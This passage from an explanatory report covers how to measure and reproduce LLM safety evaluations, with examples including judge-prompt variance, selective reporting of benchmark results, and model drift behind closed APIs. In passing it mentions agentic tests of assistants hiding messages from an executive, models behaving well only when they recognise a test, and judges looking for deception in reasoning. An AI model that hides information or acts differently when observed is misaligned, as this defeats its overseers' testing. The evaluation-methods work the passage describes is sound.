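Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, goes further and predicts how precise other designs would be. Messing models the score for one judgement as the sum of an overall mean, effects for the test item, the prompt, the judge and each pair of these, and noise. Temperature has its own terms, which turned out to be negligible. Each effect has a variance component, which measures how much scores differ because of that effect alone.

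A decision study uses these components to predict how precise an alternative evaluation design would be. Suppose the evaluator averages over N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats. Ignoring temperature, the variance of the average score is:

Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × prompt)/NV + σ²(item × judge)/NM + σ²(prompt × judge)/VM + σ²(noise)/NVMR

Adding items shrinks only the terms with N underneath. If the judge is too lenient overall, a million items won't help.

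Messing tested this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work. Four models each responded to 36 requests, and the items were the 141 pairs of request and response left after three were excluded. Three language models judged each item eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for 50,760 judgements. A similar experiment with 54,000 judgements of political slant cost $75.

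About 94% of the responses were safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about the rest. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score from the full experiment. Differences between items accounted for 20.8%, disagreements between judges about particular items for 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording for 12.4%. The average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

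We can do a small decision study with the four largest shares. Here and in the next table, 100 is the total variance of the average in the full experiment. The full experiment used three judges, so with one judge the leniency term is three times as large, or 131.4. It also used five prompts, so with one prompt and one judge the prompt × judge term is 15 times as large, or 186.

| Design | Judgements | Judge | Prompt × judge | Item | Item × judge | Total | Standard error |
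|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 judge, 141 items | 141 | 131.4 | 186.0 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 388.3 | 100% |
| 1 prompt, 1 judge, 1,269 items | 1,269 | 131.4 | 186.0 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 325.3 | 92% |
| 3 prompts, 1 judge, 141 items | 423 | 131.4 | 62.0 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 264.3 | 83% |
| 1 prompt, 3 judges, 141 items | 423 | 43.8 | 62.0 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 143.3 | 61% |
| 3 prompts, 3 judges, 141 items | 1,269 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 102.0 | 51% |
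| 5 prompts, 3 judges, 141 items, 8 repeats | 16,920 | 43.8 | 12.4 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 93.7 | 49% |

Using three prompts and three judges cuts the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, which matches Messing's projection. Spending the same money on nine times as many items would cut it by only 8%. Eight repeats and two more prompts add almost no further reduction.

These numbers depend on only three judges, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the spread between judges runs from about half the estimate to six times it. To check that no single judge was responsible for the result, Messing left out each in turn. The three judge-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, though this check can't show how a fourth judge would behave.

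Better judges may not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 24 of the items, disagreement about particular items made up 24% of the variance in single judgements with the original judges, and 61% with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to count a judge's leniency as error. Messing counts it in the main analysis and recommends adding judges first. The formula in the supplement leaves it out, in which case adding items helps most. The main analysis is right for a claim such as "6% of responses are unsafe", which readers will take to be independent of the judge. The supplement's formula suits an evaluator who has one official judge and only wants to know how that judge would rate more responses.

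Other evaluations need different designs. MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has no judge. Differences between questions within the same category made up 72% of the variance, and all prompt-related factors together made up 2.7%, so extra money should go to more questions.

Messing therefore recommends a pilot study with at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats. This takes a minimum of 450 calls with one judge, though a safety evaluator should include several judges. When Messing used a small subset of the political data as a pilot, the predicted variance was within 6% for one scoring method and 26% too low for another. This test favored the pilot, because its data were part of the full data. A pilot can identify the largest source of error but only roughly estimate its size.

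### Why the two studies seem to disagree about wording

Wording explains 79% of the variance in Zhang's table and less than 0.5% in Messing's main result. The figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals.

Only the judge's prompt varied between Zhang's 12 rates, so features of the prompt had to explain all of the variance. An experiment on marking essays shows how much the share explained depends on which variance is measured. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 153 student essays with 27 prompts each. For Gemini 3 Flash, the amount of detail in the marking criteria explained 57% of the variance in accuracy between prompts, but only 1.5% of the variance in the marks of individual essays. As with scaffolds in Gringras's results, the second share is small because individual scores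 vary a lot for other reasons. The 57% is still the relevant figure for someone choosing a prompt.

A factor that explains little of the variance between individual scores can also cause much of the error in their average. Suppose scores of 0 or 1 have a variance of 0.06, roughly what a 94% safe rate gives, and the prompt's main effect accounts for 4% of it, or 0.0024. If the evaluation uses only one prompt, this effect contributes √0.0024, or 4.9 percentage points, to the standard error, however many items there are. If the other 96% comes from the items, it contributes √(0.0576/141), or 2.0 points, with 141 items, and less as the evaluator adds more.

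This example does not apply to the prompts in Messing's data. In the supplement, about 4% of the variance in single judgements comes from an interaction between item and prompt, so a new wording raises some scores and lowers others. With 141 items, these changes mostly cancel out and contribute √(0.0024/141), or 0.4 points. The judge has a large main effect, but the main effect of wording is close to zero.

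The most important difference is that Zhang's analysis used one judge, so it could not separate a wording's general effect from its effect on that judge. The same wordings affected Messing's three judges differently, and the effects largely cancelled out in the average. For an evaluator with one prompt and one judge, this prompt × judge interaction is the largest term in the table above, at almost half of the total. Repeating Zhang's experiment with one of Messing's judges might well show that wording matters a lot.

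The rest of the difference may come from the prompts. Claude Haiku wrote most of Messing's prompts as paraphrases of a single original, and Messing warns that these may be more alike than prompts people write independently. Many of Zhang's requests are also about copyright, where judges have more room to disagree.

When an evaluator ignores these effects, collecting more data makes the reported uncertainty less trustworthy. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one prompt and one judge contained the average over all prompts and judges only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

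### What an agentic evaluation would cost

Agentic tests cost more because each run takes many calls to the target model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an assistant hides a message from a chief executive, as in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated workplace, and varies six factors, each at three levels.

| Factor | Example levels | Needs new agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Three wordings of the assistant's role | Yes |
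| Scaffold | Three common ones | Yes |
| Irrelevant messages | 5, 20 or 80 | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Low, medium or high | Yes |
| Judge | Three language models | No |
| Judge's prompt | Three wordings | No |

A full factorial design with six factors at three levels each has 3⁶ = 729 configurations. A Morris screening of the same factors with 10 paths has 10 × (6 + 1) = 70. If each configuration is run 100 times at an assumed $1 per run, the full factorial costs $72,900 and the screening costs $7,000.

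The evaluator can save most of this money by keeping the transcripts. The last two factors affect only the scoring, so the evaluator can score each transcript under all nine combinations of them. The full factorial then needs agent runs for only the 3⁴ = 81 combinations of the other four factors, or 8,100 runs. The screening still needs about 5,000. This works only if the judge acts after the run has ended. If a monitor can stop the agent partway through, changing the monitor requires new runs.

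Screening is also less attractive when results are noisy. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error from 100 runs is 3 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two configurations is 4.2. Because Morris screening uses the absolute values of the differences, a factor with no effect would appear to have an effect of about 3.4 points. One remedy is to add a dummy factor that changes nothing, such as an internal label that the model never sees, and to distrust any factor whose measured effect is not clearly larger than the dummy's.

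A full factorial handles noise better because every run provides information about every factor. Ten runs for each of the 81 combinations make 810 runs in total, with 270 at each level of each factor. The standard error of the average difference between two levels is then about 2.6 points, for $810 plus the cost of judging. This is precise enough to find the large effects, but not to measure rare behaviour or estimate each interaction. Evaluators would need far more runs to check whether a leak rate is below 1%, for example. Some runs, such as long hacking challenges, can also cost much more than $1 each.

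Existing data give some idea of how much a scaffold can matter. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. Apart from any overall difference between scaffolds, a model's score typically moved by 3.5 points depending on the scaffold. If two models are tested in only one scaffold, this variation alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 4.9 points, so they would have to be nearly 10 points apart before we could be confident that one is generally better. The published confidence intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard. When Messing included the effect of scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

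### Testing many prompts with few runs

If prompts are the main concern, an evaluator can cover many of them without running each one on every item. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose PromptEval for this in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. Suppose there are 100 prompts and 400 items, which make 40,000 combinations. An evaluator limited to 800 runs tries each prompt on eight items and each item with two prompts, choosing the pairs at random.

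PromptEval then estimates a value θ for each prompt and a difficulty β for each item. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))), and the method uses these probabilities to fill in the combinations of prompt and item that nobody ran. Averaging over the items gives an estimated score for each of the 100 prompts. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two prompts on every item.

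They suggest reading the median as typical performance and the 5th percentile as what a user with no skill at prompting might get. A safety evaluator could similarly report the 95th percentile of the harmful-response rate, which only one prompt in 20 would exceed.

The formula assumes that a prompt which makes one item easier makes every item easier. In a safety evaluation, this assumption would fail if one judge prompt were stricter about copyright and more lenient about cybercrime. An evaluator can check the assumption by running a few prompts in full. Someone also has to supply the 100 prompts for PromptEval, and its results describe only those prompts.

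### Which prompts count as equivalent?

Evaluators cannot randomly sample judge prompts the way pollsters sample voters, because they have no list of prompts to draw from and no agreed rule for what would belong on one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats the choice of acceptable prompts as part of the research question, not as a technical matter.

Zhang's table shows that the choice can reverse the result. Suppose an evaluator removed the version 3 prompts because they seemed too strict. The average harmful rate would fall from 26.2% to 21.5% across the remaining eight prompts. The share of the variance explained by structure would rise from 18% to 59%, and the share explained by wording would fall from 79% to 32%. Two evaluators with the same data would therefore disagree about whether colleagues should worry more about wording or structure, only because one of them removed four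 prompts.

Messing offers a partial rule for which prompts count as equivalent: they must have the same task or grading criteria, test content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This excludes obviously faulty prompts. One of the five MMLU prompts, which Messing excluded, did not ask the model to answer with a letter, so many answers were too long and got cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

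But all 12 of Zhang's prompts might pass this test, since they share a definition of harm and an output format. The rule also doesn't determine how much a prompt should specify. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that prompts that omit requirements are twice as likely to perform worse after a change of model or wording, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%. If a judge prompt doesn't mention paraphrased song lyrics, for example, each judge has to decide whether they count as harmful. Some apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from gaps in the definition of harm, which the evaluator should fill instead of averaging over different wordings. But Yang and colleagues warn that specifying every requirement does not consistently help, because models can't follow them all and some conflict.

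Paraphrases from a language model are cheap but probably vary too little. For judge prompts, it would be better to give several evaluators the same written definition of harm and have each write a prompt independently. The spread of results would then show whether another evaluator would have reached the same conclusion, which is usually what readers want to know. For system prompts, the relevant population is the prompts customers write, so the evaluator should sample from those if the company can provide them.

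Evaluators can also build prompts systematically from their parts. Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, did this for language models that answer opinion surveys in place of people. They combined choices of model, persona, question framing, system prompt, temperature and number of examples into 2,592 configurations and analysed 600 of them in a specification curve. The simulated Republicans and Democrats differed in the expected direction in 95% of configurations on two questions and 83% on the third. Question framing explained 16% of the variance on gun control and the choice of model 6.5%, but the model mattered most on the other two questions.

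This makes the population explicit, so readers can object to specific parts of it. It also gives every combination equal weight, including ones nobody would use. Crainic and colleagues propose a standard for reporting such choices, which would at least let readers reweight the combinations.

Readers can also misinterpret the resulting range. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper about displaying multiverse analyses, distinguishes an interest in the estimates from an interest in the specifications behind them. A reader interested in the estimates might see harmful rates from 13% to 38% and conclude that the evaluation is worthless. It is more useful to examine the specifications, asking which prompts gave the high rates and whether those prompts are reasonable. Readers can do this only if the report shows which configuration produced each result.

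### How selective reporting exploits the variation

If evaluators publish only one configuration, they can choose a convenient one and still accurately describe a real run. The average harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 is 26.2%. A developer who tried three of the 12 judge prompts at random and published the lowest rate would report 18.3% on average, and one who tried all 12 would report 13.3%. A critic could instead publish 37.5%.

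Someone who tries K configurations and reports the best one gains, on average, the standard deviation between configurations times the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is about 0.8 for three draws, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so a cheater doesn't need a large budget.

The same calculation applies to trying several versions of a model. Messing reports that Singh and colleagues documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best. If one LLM judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, Messing estimates that choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would add 56 points on the Elo scale Chatbot Arena uses. A model with a 56-point lead is expected to win 58% of comparisons. Averaging over five prompts and three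 judges would reduce the gain to 32 points.

More data help mainly when the judges are averaged. With 3,464 comparisons per model, the projected gain falls to 7 points for the averaged judges but only to 41 points for the single judge.

Readers of a methods section can find it hard to tell whether the researchers made a choice for the result it gives. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same survey data on immigration and support for welfare, some with a pro-immigration persona and some with an anti-immigration one. They produced 4,392 different analyses without major methodological errors, and the estimated effect was positive in some and negative in others. No single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones, because the sign depended on combinations of choices. A reviewer who checked each choice separately could find all of them reasonable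 and miss that someone had selected the combination for its result.

Evaluators can limit this by fixing the list of configurations before they see any results and then publishing all the results. If the prompts have to stay secret, evaluators can publish a hash of the list in advance. This would let outsiders confirm that nobody had changed the list, but not that it was the only one the evaluators had prepared.

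## What fails when the model is a closed service that changes without notice?

Agent-based modellers normally assume that they can describe the whole model, that they can rerun it, and that it won't change while they study it. All three assumptions can fail when the target model is a commercial service. Evaluators can still protect comparisons between prompts or scaffolds from most changes by ordering their runs carefully. If the provider withdraws the model, they can't rerun it, but they can rescore the answers they saved.

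### Which model answers?

Evaluators reach a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They know what they sent and which model they requested, but sometimes a different model responds. They usually don't know the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), any instructions the company adds, or the software and chips that run the model.

This happened openly with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse, looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or extracting the model's abilities to train a competitor. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged, and Anthropic told users when it did. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected organisations could use the same weights under another name, Claude Mythos 5, with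 some safeguards removed.

The same weights therefore gave three different results on hacking tests, according to the launch announcement and Anthropic's safety report on the model, the *System Card* (2026).

| How Anthropic served the weights | Result on hacking tests |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged requests | Similar to Opus 4.8 |
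| Fable 5, with flagged requests blocked | No progress |

Each result is useful. The top row is the best guide to what someone who stole the weights could do, and the middle row is the best guide to what an ordinary user can get. But a reader who knows only that someone tested "Fable 5" can't tell which system the score describes.

The default behaviour also depends on how people reach the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers flagged requests automatically. Through the API, the service blocks them and returns a refusal unless the developer has turned on the fallback. An evaluator who keeps the API's default settings therefore tests a different system from the one app users have.

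Refusals can distort the scores. *Fallbacks*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect documentation, warns that a refused test item typically scores zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model whose answers were blocked would look incapable. Evaluators can set Inspect to raise an error at each refusal, and Inspect's logs record which model produced each answer.

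Some scaffolds may cause refusals by themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a common cause: a prompt that tells the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before it answers. Järviniemi and colleagues used such a section in their simulated workplaces and found that the name of its tag hardly mattered. With a newer Claude model, including the section at all could determine whether the model answers.

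Other details of the fallback could affect an agentic test. Once Opus has taken over a conversation, Anthropic sends later requests straight to Opus for about an hour. The service recognises the conversation from its earlier text, so repeated runs that share a history could affect one another. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, Opus continues from the partial text when the evaluator is streaming (receiving the text as the model writes it) and starts again otherwise. Few evaluators would think of streaming as part of the configuration.

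At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the original system card, which listed possible methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and light additional training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of whether the model can do AI research might consist almost entirely of requests that trigger it. Even someone who had read the system card would not have known which answers were weakened.

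Anthropic reversed the policy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had kept the limits secret because people can probe a visible safeguard, and making a visible one robust therefore takes longer. But evaluators need the same details that an attacker would want.

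### Can evaluators run it again?

Closed services can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, which Thinking Machines traced to changes in server traffic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed doesn't solve this, because the seed fixes only the random draw of tokens, not their probabilities.

An evaluator using a closed API may know only the model's name, which is not enough to repeat an output exactly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the serving software, as well as the numerical precision, the state of the cache and the batching policy.

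Safety evaluators usually need a stable rate rather than identical text, so they can treat the variation as noise and average over repeated runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tested several kinds of chips and found that this variation hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The least repeatable answers will therefore tend to be those where the model has a substantial probability of either helping or refusing.

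Setting the temperature to 0 can make the estimate worse. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning that a low temperature may move variance elsewhere or bias the result. Suppose a model must answer YES or NO to 100 requests for help, and at temperature 1 it says YES to each with a probability of 40%, so it agrees to about 40 of them. At temperature 0, it always gives the more likely answer, NO, and agrees to none.

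Using temperature 0 can also reduce precision. If the probability of YES at temperature 1 varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items, the variance between items is 1/12. At temperature 0, each item becomes a definite YES or NO, and the variance rises to 1/4. An evaluator would then need three times as many items to match the precision of averaging many runs per item at temperature 1.

Losing access altogether is more serious. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, three days after its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. An evaluator halfway through a study would have lost 19 days and then resumed on a model with different safeguards.

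Providers also retire models permanently. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* already lists the model as "legacy", and the company promises to keep it only until 9 June 2027, a year after its release. A study published six months after the launch could therefore become impossible to repeat six months later, whereas Schelling's game can still be played after more than 50 years.

### Changes under the same name

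Drift is a change over time in what a model service returns under the same name. Fable 5 is a well-documented case because Anthropic announced most of the changes.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with visible fallbacks on some topics and hidden limits on AI development |
| 11 June | The revised system card describes a visible fallback instead of the hidden limits |
| 12 June | Access suspended |
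| 1 July | Access restored, with a new cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | New biology classifier, which cuts biology fallbacks by about 85% |

By August, flagged biology requests were also going to a newer model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). None of these changes required new weights. An evaluator could have sent the same biology questions to "Fable 5" in July and in late August and received answers from different models.

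Other changes come without an announcement. Error monitoring doesn't catch them because the service still responds normally. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that operators take from a day to several weeks to notice. Its example is GPT-4 in March 2023, when developers reported changes in how the model followed instructions and wrote code. Such reports are weak evidence, since users may be asking different questions or noticing more faults.

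The best measurements come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025). They monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

Log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages. They took the 24 readings before and after each point in time, averaged each token's log probability in both sets, and measured the distance between the averages. They counted a change only if this distance was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint.

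They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week evaluation of one endpoint has about a 6% chance of including a change. If changes are independent, a comparison of ten endpoints over the same four weeks has a nearly 50% chance of including at least one.

These averages may not apply to the leading closed models. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) run by hosting companies. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes, but they were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The three changes to closed models included one to Grok 4 on xAI's own service and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Evaluators should therefore record the host as well as the model.

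Chauvin and colleagues had no way to confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. A new chip or a software update could produce the same signal as new weights, and the strict threshold probably missed small changes.

### Tests of a model's identity

Checking an endpoint every hour with this method costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a multiple-choice test and $146 for a comparison of longer responses. In trials on five small models, it was also the best at telling deliberately altered copies from the originals, though its lead over the multiple-choice test was within the margin of error.

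But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method can also miss changes that matter for safety. The letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a classifier for dangerous requests, so the test would probably have missed Fable 5's new biology classifier.

Where log probabilities aren't available, outsiders have to compare text. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) provides a statistical test of whether two sets of responses could come from the same distribution, but it is much less sensitive than comparing log probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the test on smaller models that had been quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save money. It detected the quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is roughly the rate expected from false alarms alone.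 Differences in serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different.

Stronger tests need a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each answer from a service with many answers from a copy that the auditor runs. It also considers a dishonest provider that avoids detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, so evaluators can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, which they have to start collecting before the main study begins.

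### How an update can look like a prompt effect

Suppose an evaluator tests two system prompts, A and B, that have the same effect on a model. The evaluator runs A in week one and B in week two. Between the runs, an update raises the harmful rate from 10% to 15% under both prompts.

| Run order | Week one | Week two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in week one only | 10% | – | 10% |
| B, in week two only | – | 15% | 15% |
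| A, half in each week | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| B, half in each week | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |

With the first schedule, B looks five points worse than A. If each prompt has 700 runs, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, so the evaluator would confidently report an effect that doesn't exist. A sensitivity analysis would attribute all the variance between these configurations to the prompt. Collecting more data in the same order would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

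Morris screening is vulnerable for the same reason. If the evaluator finishes all the runs for one step before starting the next, a model update between the two steps looks like an effect of whichever factor changed between them.

If the evaluator shuffles all the planned runs before starting, an update affects every configuration about equally and adds noise instead of a false effect. Blocking spreads the update's effect more reliably. The evaluator divides the study into short periods and runs every configuration in each period, in random order. For the mailbox test, with 81 combinations of four factors and ten runs of each, this means running every combination once a day for ten days, which requires no extra runs.

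If an update arrives after the fifth day, each combination has five runs before it and five after. The evaluator can then include the date as a factor and estimate how much of the variance it explains. This also shows whether the update changed the effect of the prompt. For example, prompt A's harmful rate might rise from 10% to 20% while prompt B's falls from 20% to 10%. Both would average 15%, so an evaluator who left out the date would conclude that the choice of prompt makes no difference.

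Randomisation keeps a model change from biasing the comparison between prompts, but it does not correct the headline rate. An average of 12.5% over both weeks describes neither the old model nor the new one, so the evaluator should report the two periods separately if there is evidence of a change.

An LLM judge that is a closed service can drift too. To avoid mistaking this drift for a change in the target model, the evaluator can save all the transcripts and score them together at the end, in random order.

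### How many control runs does it take?

To find out whether the target model has changed, an evaluator can repeat a fixed set of control items under a fixed configuration throughout the study. The number of runs needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 10% to 15%, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680.

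| Change in the harmful rate | Independent runs needed per period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

Detecting a five-point rise between two periods therefore takes about 1,360 runs, more than the 810 in the mailbox study. The study's runs can serve as controls if they are blocked by date, but comparing 405 runs before an update with 405 after would detect the same rise only 58% of the time. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect, and most evaluators could miss a leak rate doubling from 1% to 2%.

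The runs also have to be independent. Running 68 control items ten times each gives 680 results, but answers to the same item tend to agree. The results can show quite precisely whether the model has changed on those 68 items, but they are weaker evidence about other items.

Borderline control items, which the model answers harmfully about half the time, can make an update easier to detect. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by the same amount for every item. An update that raises the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 15% on one item would raise it from 50% to about 61% on a borderline item, and detecting that larger change takes only about 300 runs per period. However, a real update may affect only some topics, so borderline items about fraud could fail to reveal a change in how the model handles biology.

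An evaluator who checks for drift every week will also get false alarms. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Where the cheap log-probability test is available, it makes sense to use it as an alarm, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest, and run more behavioural tests when it goes off. Evaluators should still run some controls on the dangerous topics, because the log-probability test can miss changes to classifiers.

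An open-weight reference model helps the evaluator find out why a target model's results changed. The evaluator downloads the reference model, fixes its software and settings, and runs the same evaluation on it throughout the study. If only the target's results change, the target service is the more likely cause, whereas a change in both models' results probably comes from the scaffold, the tools or the judge. The evaluator has to run the reference model on their own machine, because most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues found changing were open-weight models on other companies' servers.

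### What evaluators can keep

A full ODD-style description of the prompts, scaffold, simulated environment and parser stays accurate after the target model is gone, and anyone can use it to run the same test on another model.

Evaluators can also keep the transcripts. Anyone who had the 2,400 responses from Zhang's experiment could score them with a thirteenth judge prompt, or with a judge that did not exist at the time, even if all six target models had been retired. This is valuable because judges had a large effect on the results. Saved transcripts also let later researchers correct a faulty parser or apply a new definition of harm to old models' responses.

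Stored transcripts can't show what the model would have done in another situation. With them, evaluators in the mailbox study could keep varying the judge and its prompt indefinitely, but not the other four factors. For example, if a new scaffold would have shown the agent a different message on its second turn, the old transcript can't show what would have happened next.

A transcript should include everything the service returns, such as the time of each call, the model that answered, and any refusal or fallback. Inspect can search old logs for fallbacks, so an evaluator who later learns about a routing problem can still identify the affected results. But a transcript can't include information the service doesn't return. Anthropic offers users a summary of the model's reasoning, so a later judge looking for signs of deception may have only that summary to examine.

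### What only the provider can supply

Providers can make evaluations easier to repeat by offering a pinned snapshot, a dated model version that they promise not to change. Evaluators should use one whenever they can. But the promise may cover only the weights, and Fable 5 behaved differently in June, July and August without needing new weights. For safety testing, a snapshot would also have to include the classifiers, the fallback rules and any hidden instructions. Providers have a good reason to resist this, because a frozen classifier would keep letting through attacks they have since learned to block. They could offer the old version only to approved evaluators.

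An easier remedy is for the service to return a build identifier, or system fingerprint, with each answer. This is a code that the provider changes whenever it changes the system. Evaluators can use it to separate runs made before a change from runs made after, although it doesn't make the old system available again. None of the 28 simulation papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed reported one. The identifier is useful only if the provider updates it after every change that can affect the answers, and outsiders have to trust the provider to do so.

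Providers could also offer repeatable outputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system called LLM-42, which generates text at normal speed, checks it under fixed conditions, and redoes any part that differs. The extra work is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs repeatable results, so a provider could offer this to evaluators without slowing down everyone else.

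Archived access would solve more of the problem. The provider would store a retired model together with its safeguards and serving software, and run it again when an approved researcher asked. Researchers could then test an old model with new prompts, which isn't possible with stored transcripts. The archive would require money, engineering time, and strong security.

Outside auditors might be able to check that an archived or pinned model is the right one. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the provider and the checker use the same sampling seed, so that a trusted copy of the model should produce nearly the same tokens despite small numerical differences. An auditor with secure access to the weights could run this check on a closed model and publish only whether the outputs matched.

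Such auditors may soon exist. In December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors are to "monitor model safety", with deadlines for control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and the companies will hire their own auditors.

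How much an audit helps evaluators depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor who only reads a company's test reports can't tell whether the tested system is the one customers are using. To check that, the auditor would need a dated record of every change to the weights, classifiers and hidden instructions, and permission to run the archived versions.

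## Does a result that survives perturbation show that a model is safe?

No, it shows that the result doesn't depend much on the choices the evaluator varied. The result may still be wrong, it may be an average that hides the worst behaviour, and the model may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. These problems affect sensitivity analysis more than ODD-style descriptions, since few people would mistake a complete description for evidence of safety.

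### Stable but wrong

A measurement is reliable if it stays about the same when irrelevant conditions change, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found a scorer that is reliable but almost useless. They took five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer (a judge with its instructions and threshold), and applied every scorer to 13 open models' responses to every set of prompts. The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark counted 97.4% of the responses to its own prompts as unsafe, and nearly all the responses to the other benchmarks' prompts. An evaluator who varied only the prompts would have called this result very robust. But on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the other four scorers counted about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses as unsafe.

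Varying the scorer exposed this error because the other scorers didn't share it, but some errors are common to all of them. Suppose a model gives a confident but unworkable recipe for a poison. Judges without enough knowledge of chemistry may all rate the response as dangerous, however the evaluator words their instructions.

Labels from human experts can reveal a shared error. If chemists label a random sample of the responses, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge flags harmful responses (h) and how often it flags harmless ones (f). The corrected harmful rate is then

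(flagged rate − f) / (h − f)

If the judge flags 12% of all responses, including 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, the corrected rate of harmful responses is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. The correction is only as accurate as the labels, and experts may disagree about topics such as privacy.

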